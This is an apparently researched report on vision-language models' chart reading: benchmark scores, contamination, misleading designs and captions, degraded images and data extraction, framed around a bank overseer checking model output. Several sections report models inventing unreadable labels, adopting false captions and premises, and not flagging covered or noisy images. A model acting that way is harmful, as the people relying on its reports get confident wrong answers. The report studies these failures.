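Tools such as cropping and code added 9.4 points for Opus 4.8 and 4.6 points for Fable 5. The column without tools is the better comparison with people reading by eye. Changes in scoring can also affect the trend. According to *Section 6*, another part of the first summary, Anthropic replaced the model that grades the answers because the old one had made formatting errors, and started including the models' reasoning in the graded text. Anthropic retested its earlier models under the new rules. Including the reasoning noticeably changed only Opus 4.6's score on CharXiv, so that score is the least certain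 in the table.

High scores on a public benchmark can partly reflect familiarity with it. Mercor, a company that makes AI benchmarks, has an extended version of CharXiv and lists some models' scores on both versions. Four models scored 9 to 12 points lower on the extended version.

| Model | Original CharXiv | Mercor's version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 82.7% | −11.9 |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | 94.1% | 82.9% | −11.2 |
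| GPT-5.4 | 93.4% | 82.7% | −10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.1% | 82.9% | −9.2 |

Contamination could explain the drop if the extended version includes questions that weren't in the models' training data. The original questions have been public since 2024, and a model trained on them and their answers can score well without reading the charts well. The models may also have learned from the research papers in which the charts appeared. But the new questions could also be harder, or their answer key could contain more mistakes, and Mercor doesn't describe how it extended the benchmark.

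The scores slightly favour the explanation that Mercor's questions are harder. The four models were up to 2.5 points apart on the original, but within 0.2 points of each other on Mercor's version. If contamination were the main cause of the drop, models from different developers would probably have lost different amounts, depending on what was in their training data. The questions themselves seem a more likely reason that all four scored about 83 percent, since about a sixth of the questions may be too hard for all of them or have wrong answers in the key. This is weak evidence, because three of the four models come from OpenAI and may have had similar training data.

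Testing people on Mercor's questions would largely show why models score lower on them. If people scored about 80 percent again, the new questions would be no harder for them, and contamination would be the likelier explanation for the models' drop. If people also scored ten points lower, harder questions would explain most of the drop. Mercor publishes no human score, so it is also unclear whether a model that scores 83 percent on its version does better or worse than people.

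### ChartMuseum

*ChartMuseum* (2025) was a response to benchmarks that models could largely solve by reading text. The paper describes an initial test that used artificial charts and questions that a reader could answer only by looking. As the charts became visually more complex, the models' accuracy fell sharply while people's held steady. The benchmark itself has 1,162 expert-written questions about real charts from 184 sources.

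Several models now score above 80 percent on ChartMuseum, according to Surge AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models. It adds that many of the remaining errors on older chart benchmarks seem to be mistakes in the answer keys. If so, even a perfect reader could not reach 100 percent, and a model that scored higher than a perfect reader would probably have learned the wrong answers along with the right ones. Surge AI has an interest in calling the older benchmarks exhausted, because it uses that argument to introduce its own new benchmark.

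The rise on ChartMuseum is open to the same doubts as the rise on CharXiv. A higher total also doesn't show that the original weakness is gone, because a model can gain points by reading labels or calculating more accurately. A better test would be to repeat the artificial-chart experiment on current models and check whether their accuracy still falls with complexity while people's does not.

### Charts from professional work

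Surge AI's benchmark, Chartography, uses charts that professionals read in their work. They include survival curves from medical trials, price charts from finance, contour maps, wind roses (circular charts of how often the wind blows from each direction) and Sankey diagrams, in which the width of a band shows the size of a flow. People who work with such charts wrote the questions, and other experts reviewed them. Most questions require estimating values that aren't printed on the chart, and many require combining several readings in a calculation.

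The grading differs from the older tests. The expert who wrote each question supplied an answer, the steps that lead to it and a range of acceptable answers based on how precisely the chart can be read. One question asks for the height at the 50th percentile for a four-year-old girl. The answer is 100.5 centimetres, and anything from 100 to 101 is accepted. The 5 percent rule used for ChartQA would accept anything from about 95.5 to 105.5, a range ten times as wide. On a growth chart, an error of that size would put a child at a very different percentile. The same set of answers can therefore score much lower under this rule than under the older one.

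At launch, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 45 percent right, and most others scored between about 10 and 40 percent. Surge AI sorted the errors into five types.

- Models missed thin or faint marks. In one Sankey diagram, every model found the largest flow into a sector and overlooked three thinner ones beside it.
- They found the right curve or contour but misread its value, for example by placing a peak two gridlines too low.
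- They failed on three-dimensional surfaces, where none of them used the projected gridlines that help people read such plots.
- They broke unwritten professional rules. An engineering chart gave the size of the stone apron that protects the ground below a drainage pipe, and the flow in the question was lower than any on the curve. Engineers then use the lowest plotted value, but most models extended the curve.
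- They made one bad reading in an otherwise correct calculation, or rounded too early.

An overseer would find the last type of error hard to catch, because most of the model's explanation is right. More computation did not reliably help. Surge AI found that when models reasoned longer, they often kept an early misreading instead of correcting it.

People probably make some of these errors too. Someone without engineering training would have no reason to know the rule about the lowest plotted value, and a hurried reader might overlook thin bands next to a thick one. Surge AI gives no human score, so the list shows how models differ from an expert's answer key, but it is unknown how they differ from human readers, expert or not.

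By July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 included Chartography among its image tests and had dropped CharXiv and ChartMuseum. The low scores later rose, and the best score passed 73 percent in November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The table compares the results on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page with those Google DeepMind published.

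| Model | Anthropic's table | Google DeepMind's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.4% | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.4% | 66.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.8% | 46.2% |

The two companies' figures for the same Claude models differ by 1.4 and 1.9 points. The top four models are within 2.4 points of each other, so their order is weak evidence of which is better. The gap between them and the 45 percent at launch is far too large to be explained by such differences in measurement.

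Contamination is possible here as well, since Surge AI has put all the questions online and developers may have trained their models on similar charts. But even if familiarity added ten points, as it might on CharXiv, the leading models would still score above 60 percent without it, so most of the improvement is probably real. Neither company breaks the scores down by type of error, so it is less clear what has improved. Models could have gained 28 points by learning professional rules, reading values more precisely or missing fewer thin lines, and only the last two would be changes in vision.

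### Equal scores and unequal errors

Models have become accurate enough that, if the bank wants a number from a chart, a leading model of late 2026 is probably at least as reliable as an average reader. On CharXiv's reasoning questions, it does better than the people who took the test in 2024. But the human standard differs between benchmarks. The people in CHART-6 were mostly online workers, while Chartography compares models with specialists, each in their own field. A model that misses a quarter of Chartography's questions may still beat the bank's overseer on nearly all of them, because she has no experience of specialist tasks such as sizing a stone apron.

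Accuracy is much weaker evidence of shared errors. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.5 percent on CharXiv without tools, the same as people. If people are treated as a single reader, its error consistency with them could still be anywhere from −0.24 to 1. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.9 percent, so its error consistency with people could be at most 0.68.

The difference matters if the overseer is supposed to catch the model's mistakes. Out of 1,000 questions like those in CharXiv, Fable 5 would get 111 wrong and people would get 195 wrong. An overseer with average human accuracy would also miss all 111 of the model's errors if the two sets of errors overlapped as much as possible, about 22 if they were unrelated, and none if they never overlapped.

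Models can also reach similar scores by different methods. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models 161 questions about scientific images, including charts, along with tools for running code and inspecting the image. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol 59 percent, but Claude used its tools 3.6 times as often per question. A score that matches people's is therefore poor evidence that a model works the way people do.

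Much of the data for a newer comparison of errors already exists. The Stanford AIMS Lab has published the results of 37 models on each of 5,000 CharXiv questions. Adding human answers to the same questions would let researchers calculate correlations and error consistency for all 37 models. Collecting those answers need not be expensive. For ChartQA-Human, Verma and colleagues paid 50 people $15.50 an hour to answer 25 questions each, which gave them ten human answers per question and a ceiling of 0.89.

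## Misleading designs and misleading captions

The charts in most benchmarks follow the usual conventions, but charts in real reports sometimes break them. Suppose the northern branch wrongly rejected 42 applications and the southern branch 45, and the bank's bar chart has a truncated axis, which starts at 40 instead of 0. The southern bar is two and a half times as tall as the northern one, although the southern branch made only about 7 percent more errors. A title such as "Errors surge in the south" could give the same impression even if the axis started at 0.

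The most informative experiments use a fair chart and a misleading chart of the same data, and ask the same question about both. Without the fair chart, researchers can't tell whether the misleading design caused a wrong answer, because the reader might have misread a fair chart too.

### Which designs mislead people

*How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?* (Pandey, Rall and colleagues, 2015), an early experiment with online workers, tested four techniques: truncated axes, inverted axes, stretched or squashed charts, and shapes whose area exaggerates a value. An inverted axis can make a rise look like a fall. The other three make a difference look larger or smaller than it is. A course commentary on the study, also titled *How Deceptive Are Deceptive Visualizations?*, reports that stretching or squashing the chart misled people most.

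In *Various Misleading Visual Features in Misleading Graphs*, Rho, Rau and colleagues (2024) compared 14 misleading designs. They drew each of 56 data sets as a fair chart and as a misleading one, and showed all 112 charts to students at a US university. They asked the students to work quickly, as people do when they scroll through social media. The 68 students who passed an attention check averaged about 13 seconds per question.

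Rho and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a right answer are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. The odds ratio is the odds on the fair version divided by the odds on the misleading version, so a value of 1 means the design made no difference. The last column of the table shows what each ratio would mean if 90 percent of readers got the fair version right.

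| Misleading design | Odds ratio | Right answers on the misleading version, if 90% are right on the fair one |
|---|---|---|
| Line chart with uneven time intervals | 15.4 | 37% |
| Line chart with an inverted vertical axis | 7.1 | 56% |
| Line chart with two vertical axes | 6.3 | 59% |
| Pie chart drawn in 3D | 4.2 | 68% |
| Scatter plot with a logarithmic axis | 2.9 | 76% |
| Bar chart drawn in 3D | 1.8 | 84% |
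| Bar chart with a truncated axis | 1.4 | 86% |
| Map with an inverted colour scale | 1.1 | 89% |

Some designs had no significant effect, including bars made of pictures and axes that extend far above the data. Half of the charts were misleading, which may have made the students suspicious. An overseer reading a routine monthly report has less reason to be.

The small effect of truncated bars is surprising, because they are probably the best-known misleading design. Yang, Restrepo and Stanley (2019), in *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*, reported the more worrying result that people who were better at reading graphs were no less affected. Even PhD students in quantitative fields were susceptible, though slightly less than PhD students in the humanities when neither group had been warned about truncated axes. Visible cues, such as a break drawn in the axis, don't remove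 the effect either.

The two results probably differ because the questions were different. Rho's students had to type in a number, which gave them a reason to look at the axis. Their answer counted as correct if it was closer to the value implied by the axis than to the one implied by the bar heights. Experiments on truncation often ask instead how large a difference seems, and people can answer that from the bars alone. An overseer may correctly work out that 45 is 7 percent more than 42 and still get the impression that the southern branch has a serious problem.

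Axis problems are also common in practice. Rho and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 misleading charts from search engines and social media in which a poor choice of axis was the most frequent problem, at about 29 percent.

### Ten models on paired charts

*Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2026) used the same paired method to test models. Its benchmark, VisDeception, has 100 pairs of charts for each of eight misleading designs. The data come from real charts, and the two versions in a pair differ only in the misleading feature. The models received an ordinary question about each chart, with no hint that the chart might be misleading.

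Every question has seven ordered answers. For a line chart, they run from 1, a strong decrease, to 7, a strong increase. A program works out the correct answer from the data, so it is the same for both versions. Mahbub and colleagues then calculate a Deception Score:

Deception Score = average of ( |answer on misleading chart − correct answer| − |answer on fair chart − correct answer| )

If the correct answer is 3 and a model chooses 4 on the fair chart and 6 on the misleading one, its errors are 1 and 3, so the pair contributes 3 − 1 = 2 to the average. If the error on the fair chart weren't subtracted, a model that is always one step off would look as if the misleading charts had fooled it.

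The table shows the scores of four of the ten models.

| Misleading design | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-32B (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted axis | 1.97 | 2.19 | 0.18 | 2.11 |
| Chart type that doesn't suit the data, such as a line joining unrelated categories | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 1.80 |
| Shapes out of proportion to the data | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Map colours that are out of order or hard to tell apart | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
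| Truncated axis | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.15 |
| Two vertical axes | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| Pie or ring chart in 3D | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Stretched or squashed chart | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.62 |

Inverted axes were by far the most harmful design. Eight of the ten models scored between 1.97 and 2.61 on them. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.39. If a line shows a moderate increase, the correct answer is 6. A model that mistakes it for a moderate decrease answers 2, an error of four steps, so a model that misread half of such charts this way would score about 2.

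This one design also accounts for half of GPT-4o's total score and about two-thirds of Claude Haiku's. Without it, their averages would fall to 0.29 and 0.17. The bank could remove much of the risk for these two models by checking its charts for inverted axes. If the code that draws a chart is available, software can do this without analyzing the image.

A Deception Score near 0 is harder to interpret than a high one. Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest model with results, averaged 0.25, half of GPT-4o's score. It scored exactly 0 on truncated axes and on charts with two axes, though the paper gives no significance test for either result. The model would get these zeros if it gave the same answer to both versions of every chart. A model that ignored the image would also score 0, so a score near 0 is a sign of robustness only if the model reads fair charts well.

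The paper is inconsistent in places. It sometimes gives the number of pairs as 1,600, but eight designs with 100 pairs each make 800 pairs, or 1,600 images. The 16,000 answers it reports for ten models also fit 800 pairs. The results discussion mentions Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the model list and tables name the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, which is probably correct. The list also includes three InternVL models for which the paper reports no results, and omits Qwen3-VL-32B, for which it does report results. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

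### Are models misled by the same designs as people?

Mahbub and colleagues show that models are vulnerable to misleading chart designs. They didn't test people on their charts, so their results don't show whether people are vulnerable in the same way.

Four of the designs also appear in Rho's experiment, which allows a rough comparison. The students had the most trouble with inverted axes, followed by two vertical axes, 3D pies and truncated bars. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-32B also had the most trouble with inverted axes, but truncated bars came second, followed by two vertical axes and 3D pies. 3D pies misled the students much more than truncated bars did, and the reverse was true for the three models.

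Part of this difference could come from the tasks. The students had to rank all the slices of a pie by size, and a single swap made the answer wrong. The models rated charts on a seven-point scale, where a small misjudgment may not change the answer. A proper comparison would require giving people and models the same charts and questions.

Models and people may also differ on stretched and squashed charts. These had little effect on most models, but they may have been the most misleading design for the people in Pandey's experiment. The wording matters here too, because VisDeception's answers for line charts define a moderate increase as one that covers 25 to 75 percent of the axis range, a share that stretching doesn't change. People who judge how fast a line rises have only its slope to go by, and stretching changes the slope.

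Inverted axes are the clearest case of a weakness that people and models share. Both seem to rely on the convention that higher on the page means more, so many models would be a poor check on an overseer's reading of such a chart.

### Describing the chart before answering

Mahbub and colleagues also tried to make models more robust by splitting the task into two steps. In the first step, the model writes a structured description of the chart, including the data values, the range and direction of each axis, and whether the chart is drawn in 3D. In the second, the model is given both the image and the description, then answers the question. The instructions never mention deception, but the description has an optional field for "visual warnings", which is a mild hint.

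The average Deception Score fell for eight of the ten models. GPT-4o's score went from 0.50 to 0.26 and Qwen3-VL-32B's from 0.62 to 0.37. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest relative drop, 76 percent, because its score started low and fell from 0.099 to 0.024. GPT-4o's absolute drop was more than three times as large as Gemini's.

Inverted axes remained a problem. GPT-4o's score on them fell only from 1.97 to 1.35, so it still reversed many trends. Qwen3-VL-32B improved more, from 2.11 to 0.95, but it got worse on truncated axes, where its score doubled from 0.15 to 0.30. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-2B did slightly worse overall with the description than without it.

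To find out why, Mahbub and colleagues compared the two Gemini models on 50 misleading charts. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes correctly noted that an axis was inverted but still based its answer on the slope of the line. On other charts, it copied a value wrongly into the description and based its answer on that value. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided both mistakes more often.

The description may help an overseer even when it doesn't change the model's answer. If it gives the range of the vertical axis as 50 down to 0, she can check that against the chart in a few seconds, but to check an answer such as "errors fell moderately" she has to read the whole chart again.

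### False captions and false premises

Charts can mislead without any visual trick. The Visualization Design Lab's *How People Actually Lie With Charts* (2023) summarises an analysis of 10,000 Twitter posts, in which people often used conventional charts to support misleading arguments. The text around a chart can also change what people see in it. When Ha-Kyung Kong and colleagues showed people the same charts under titles with opposite slants in 2018, people took away opposite main messages.

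In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trust the text or the image. They collected 250 bar, line and pie charts from research papers. For 100 of these charts, they rewrote the caption to include two or three plausible but false claims, then asked eight models to describe the chart. They measured a model's resistance to captions as the share of false claims on which its description followed the image rather than the caption.

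They also asked three kinds of trick question about the charts, which translate easily to the bank's report:

- The question assumes something that isn't in the chart: "How does the northern branch compare with the target line at 20?" The chart has no target line.
- The question contains a wrong number: "Given that the northern branch had about 50 errors, how does it compare with the southern branch?" The bar shows 40.
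- The chart can't answer the question: "Is the difference between the branches statistically significant?"

A model scored 1 for rejecting the premise or responding that it couldn't answer, 0.5 for hedging, and 0 for answering the question as asked. The last column of the table comes from a test with blurred labels.

| Model | False captions | Element not in the chart | Wrong number | Unanswerable question | Admitted that a blurred label was unreadable |
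|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 7% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 5% |

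The two strongest models resisted about nine in ten false claims in captions, while Phi-4 repeated 95 percent of them. If a report had 20 charts with one false claim in each caption, a model that resists 89 percent of false claims would still repeat about two.

A general quality score would not reveal this problem. Oamen and colleagues also rated each description from 0 to 100 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. GPT-5.2 scored 91.6 with the original captions on all 250 charts and 91.3 with the false captions on only 100. Phi-4's corresponding scores were 62.2 and 61.7, although it had accepted nearly all the false claims. The rewritten captions still contained a lot of correct information, which made the descriptions more complete and probably offset some of the false claims' effect on the scores.

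Most models were better at refusing unanswerable questions than at rejecting false assumptions. In Oamen and colleagues' table, assumptions about missing elements were the most effective trick for five of the eight models, though the paper's conclusion extends this to all eight. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-235B did slightly worse on wrong numbers, and Phi-4 did equally badly on both. Oamen and colleagues compare the effect with 1970s eyewitness research, which found that asking people about "the" broken headlight could make them remember one that had never existed. If an overseer asks a model why errors rose in March when they didn't, the model may explain the supposed rise without correcting the mistake.

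Oamen and colleagues suspect that some models follow captions because training made them trust the text they receive, not because they can't see the chart. Their main example is Gemma, which resisted false captions better than Phi-4. They say Gemma was worse at describing charts, but their table shows it was better (69.1 points against 62.2). Qwen3-VL-30B is a better example because it described charts more accurately than Gemma (74.4 points) but accepted more false claims. So the ability to describe a chart doesn't fully determine how much a model trusts the caption, though this alone doesn't establish that training is the reason.

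GPT-4o wrote the trick questions, which people reviewed, and graded the answers. When a different model, Mistral Large, wrote the tests for 50 of the charts, GPT-5.2's resistance to false captions stayed at 0.89, and its resistance to the trick questions differed by only 0.06. The study reports no human answers to the same tests, so we don't know whether a careful reader would resist more than 89 percent of the false claims or a hurried one would do as badly as the weaker models.

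### Blurred, covered and damaged charts

An overseer may also work from a poor scan or a compressed screenshot that is missing some of the information. Oamen and colleagues tested this by blurring single labels. Some labels, such as the name of one category in a pie chart, were impossible to recover. Others, such as a number on an evenly spaced axis, could be worked out from the rest of the chart. A good reader should work out a label when the chart allows it and otherwise admit that it is unreadable.

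When asked directly about an unrecoverable label, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it couldn't read the label in 71 percent of cases. GPT-5.2 did so in 8 percent and made up an answer in 96 percent, so it must have done both in some cases. In one chart, GPT-5.2 gave the blurred label "Academic Funding" as "Customer Support", a category that wasn't in the chart. The models' guesses about such labels were right only 5 to 14 percent of the time.

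Whether a model mentions a blurred label also depends on the question. When Oamen and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to read the label, it mentioned the problem in 8 percent of cases, compared with 23 percent when they asked for a general description. They suggest that direct questions push models towards a definite answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern, mentioning the problem in 71 percent of cases with direct questions and 59 percent in descriptions.

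The models guessed more successfully when the chart contained enough information to recover a label. When they gave an answer in these cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct 66 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 was correct 59 percent of the time. An overseer may not be able to tell from the reply whether an answer is a reasonable inference or an invention. She would have to ask the model whether it read the label or worked it out, and then check the image herself.

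Rotating the charts lowered quality scores for whole descriptions by between 15 and 21 points, while visual noise made little difference for most models. Oamen and colleagues also showed each chart on its original page of the research paper, as a model would see it in a PDF file. In their table, seven of the eight models scored at least 6 points lower than they did on all 250 charts, with GPT-5.2 losing 14 points and Gemma 34, although they describe the drops as modest, at 2 to 5 points for most models. Results from cropped charts are not a reliable guide for a bank that uploads whole pages.

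Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025), in *Losing the Plot*, damaged charts more severely. They wrote a multiple-choice question for each of 100 complex charts, in which the model had to find the one false statement. They then added blur, noise and other damage, or covered as much as 7 percent of the image. The table shows how many of the 100 questions each model answered correctly and, in brackets, how often it pointed out the poor quality or asked for a better image.

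| Image | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 76 | 88 |
| Important details covered | 60 | 65 | 76 |
| Strong noise | 59 (0) | 68 (0) | 67 (0) |
| Strong motion blur | 49 (6) | 45 (25) | 77 (0) |
| Strongly out of focus | 54 (20) | 51 (9) | 50 (11) |

The models sometimes mentioned blur but almost never mentioned noise, low contrast or compression. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 21 correct answers under strong noise without flagging the problem once. When part of a chart was covered, the models often answered from the visible part without mentioning that the rest was hidden.

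The study lists the same accuracy and number of warnings for Claude and Gemini on three of the ten kinds of strong damage, which may be a copying mistake. ChatGPT and Gemini helped write the questions, which could have favoured the models from OpenAI and Google.

Shin and colleagues describe some of the damaged charts as nearly impossible for people to read, but they report no test with people. The models answered about half of the questions correctly, which gives some reason to doubt this description. That score would have been difficult to reach with unreadable charts, unless the statements themselves revealed which one was false. Testing a few human readers could settle this. It would also be useful to know how often people say they can't read a chart, since the models rarely say so.

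### Answers from memory

A model may also answer a question about a chart using what it learned in training. For example, it has probably learned the rough populations of large countries, so it can answer a question about a chart of them correctly without reading the bars, or incorrectly if the chart shows something unusual. Researchers can test for this by changing the plotted data so that the correct answer differs from the one the model learned.

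The evidence on charts is thin. Dong and Crisan (2025), in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, review several studies that gave models VLAT, the 2016 visualization literacy test. Hong and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini scored below people on a modified version and relied on internal knowledge. Li and colleagues found that similar models did as well as people or better. Memorization could explain the difference, since VLAT and its answers have been public for years. But Dong and Crisan note that commercial models change so quickly that even studies done close together have produced different results.

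Rho and colleagues explain that readers also use what they know about graphs and the subject to refine their first impression of a chart, and that irrelevant knowledge can lead them to a wrong conclusion. An overseer who believes that the southern branch is careless may take a small difference as confirmation. She and the model could therefore make the same kind of error because of different beliefs, or agree on a wrong answer because they share a belief.

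Facts learned in training are a smaller risk for the bank's internal figures, because no model's training data included last month's rejections at the northern branch. But a model may still have learned general patterns, such as errors falling after a new system is introduced, and a caption that fits such a pattern could be more likely to mislead it. The bank could check this by giving the model two charts with the same caption, one in which errors fall and one in which they rise.

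### A model that isn't fooled may not warn anyone

An overseer who wants the right numbers should prefer a model that misleading designs don't affect. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes close to this on truncated axes, with a Deception Score of −0.01. Such a model could read the bank's chart with an axis that starts at 40 and correctly report that the southern branch made about 7 percent more errors than the northern one. But if a colleague asks the same model whether the chart is ready for the board, it may approve the chart, because the truncated axis didn't make it misread the values.

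A model that is easily misled is no better at giving a useful warning. Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 0.66 on truncated axes, might describe the southern branch to the colleague as doing far worse, without detecting that the axis caused this impression. To give a useful warning, a model has to identify both what the data show and what a person is likely to see in the chart.

Models can often identify a chart feature that warrants a warning, but predicting its effect on readers is harder. In the experiment with structured descriptions, models frequently noted truncated or inverted axes without being told to look for misleading features. However, a model that flagged every departure from the usual rules would warn equally about bars made of pictures, which had no significant effect on Rho's students, and uneven time intervals, which had the largest effect. To give a useful warning, a model would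 also need information about how the board will use the chart, since a truncated axis may do little harm to readers who calculate a ratio but leave others with an exaggerated impression.

Rho's 56 pairs of charts would make a good test of this ability. A researcher could show a model each chart, ask what percentage of students answered the question correctly, and compare its predictions with the actual results. A model that only recognises broken rules would predict a drop in accuracy for all 14 designs. A model that understands how people read charts would predict a large drop for inverted axes. For truncated bars, it would predict a small drop when the question asks for a number and a larger one when the question asks how big the difference looks.

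## Extracting the data before answering

A model that is poor at reading pictures may still be good at working with numbers. A common remedy for chart-reading errors is therefore to have the model first extract the data from the image, as a table or a specification (code that describes how to draw the chart), and then answer from that. Using a table can remove the effect of a truncated axis, because a table has no axis, but it also removes most of the information about what the overseer sees.

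### From image to table to answer

Suppose the bars on the bank's chart represent 42 wrong rejections in the north, 45 in the south and 48 in the east, but the values aren't printed. Someone asks how many more errors the south made than the north. The model reads the branch names, estimates where each bar ends on the axis, and writes a table with three rows. It then takes the north and south rows, subtracts 42 from 45, and answers that the south made 3 more errors, or about 7 percent more.

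If the model had put the northern bar at 43, its reading would be only 2.4 percent too high, which many benchmarks would count as correct. But the difference would be 2 instead of 3, a third too small. If the model had swapped the two labels, it would report that the north did worse. Neither mistake would change the answer to a question about which branch made the most errors, so the harm depends on the question.

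Better arithmetic can't correct errors in the extracted table. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) points out that a system also has to find the errors that matter and decide how to handle them. This is hard when a separate text-only model answers the question, because that model can't check the table against the chart.

Extraction works well on simple charts but is much less reliable on crowded ones. In *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026) drew 1,000 charts from World Bank data. These charts had no printed values and about seven times as many data points as the charts in ChartQA. They scored extraction from 0 to 100, giving credit for entries with the right labels and values close to the true ones.

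| Model | ChartQA | World Bank charts | Grouped bars only | Area charts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84.8 | 51.3 | 67.9 | 29.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.7 | 61.0 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 87.8 | 95.2 | 79.2 |

The three models are within 4 points of each other on ChartQA but up to 37 points apart on the harder charts, so a bank should test extraction on charts like its own. GPT-5.1 lost the most points to misread values, and labels were rarely the problem.

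Berkane and colleagues also had several weaker models extract each chart's data up to 20 times and took the median of each value, which raised scores by 1 to 8 points. Tables tended to be worse when the runs disagreed, but the correlation was modest (between −0.30 and −0.37). Disagreement is a reason to recheck a table, but agreement is weaker evidence that the table is right, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

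### Writing out the data first

The simplest version of the remedy is a prompt. In *Charts-of-Thought*, Das, Tarun and Mueller (2025) told models to list all the chart's values in a table, sort them, check the table against the chart, and answer using only the corrected table. They tested the prompt on a version of VLAT with new data, so that memorised answers would not help.

| Model | Plain prompt, correct out of 53 | Charts-of-Thought, correct out of 53 | VLAT score, plain | VLAT score, Charts-of-Thought |
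|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 34.7 | 42.0 | 23.5 | 35.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 42.7 | 46.7 | 37.7 | 42.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.3 | 50.3 | 39.9 | 49.4 |

The VLAT score includes a penalty for guessing. People averaged 28.8 on the original test, so Gemini and Claude already scored higher than people with the plain prompt.

One question shows why the method helps. Finding the number of months in which coffee was cheaper than in December 2014 requires comparing December with each of the other months. The correct answer is 12. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 answered 5 and the other two models answered 9. With Charts-of-Thought, the other two models answered correctly and GPT-4.5 answered 11, an error that a single misread month would be enough to cause.

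While developing the prompt, Das and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 18 percent without the instruction to make a table, and that the checking step raised accuracy by 14 percent. But the prompt made GPT-4.5 and Gemini worse at reading treemaps, which show values as nested rectangles. In another test, with 629 questions about other charts, Claude scored 70 percent, compared with 31 percent for GPT-4 in an earlier study. Das and colleagues didn't test Claude with a plain prompt there, so the higher score could be due to the prompt, the newer model, or both.

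### Replacing a misleading picture

With Charts-of-Thought, the model still sees the image, which may be a disadvantage if the image is misleading. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that keep the image with methods that replace it. On 143 misleading charts, 19 models from 2023 and 2024 averaged 26.4 percent, barely better than the 25.6 percent expected from guessing. The researchers then tested six corrections on three mid-sized open models. The table shows the three models' average accuracy.

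| Correction | Misleading charts | Fair charts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 54.1% |
| Warning that names the misleading design | 25.7% | 54.6% |
| Picture plus extracted axis labels | 24.5% | 52.2% |
| Picture plus extracted table | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| Picture plus table and axis labels | 25.7% | 50.5% |
| Extracted table only | 42.0% | 47.0% |
| Chart redrawn from the extracted table | 32.4% | 50.5% |

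The extracted table helped only when it replaced the image. Tonglet and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on the image when they have both. In *Does visualization help AI understand data?*, Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025) found a similar effect. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 counted clusters less accurately when given correct numbers with a scatterplot of different data than when given the numbers alone, and they mentioned the mismatch in only 7 of 800 trials.

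Working from the table lowered accuracy on fair charts by about 7 points, because the extraction introduced errors that a direct reading would have avoided. A second model redrew the charts by writing code that plotted the extracted table with the default settings of Matplotlib, a common charting library. Redrawing improved accuracy on misleading charts about half as much as working from the table did, and lowered it less on fair ones.

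A chart's misleading design can also corrupt the extracted data. Tonglet and colleagues checked the tables from one of the models, InternVL2.5-8B. The tables were correct for 81 percent of charts with truncated axes, 15 percent of those with inverted axes, 8 percent of 3D charts and none of the charts with two vertical axes. A truncated axis does little harm to the extraction because the top of the bar still lines up with the right number.

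Inverted axes were the most harmful design in the VisDeception benchmark, and extraction offers little protection against them. Suppose errors rise from 10 to 40 on a chart with 0 at the top and 50 at the bottom. A model that assumes the usual direction will write 40 for January and 10 for December. The table then shows a fall, with no sign that the axis was unusual. (The structured descriptions in VisDeception reduce this risk by recording the direction of each axis.)

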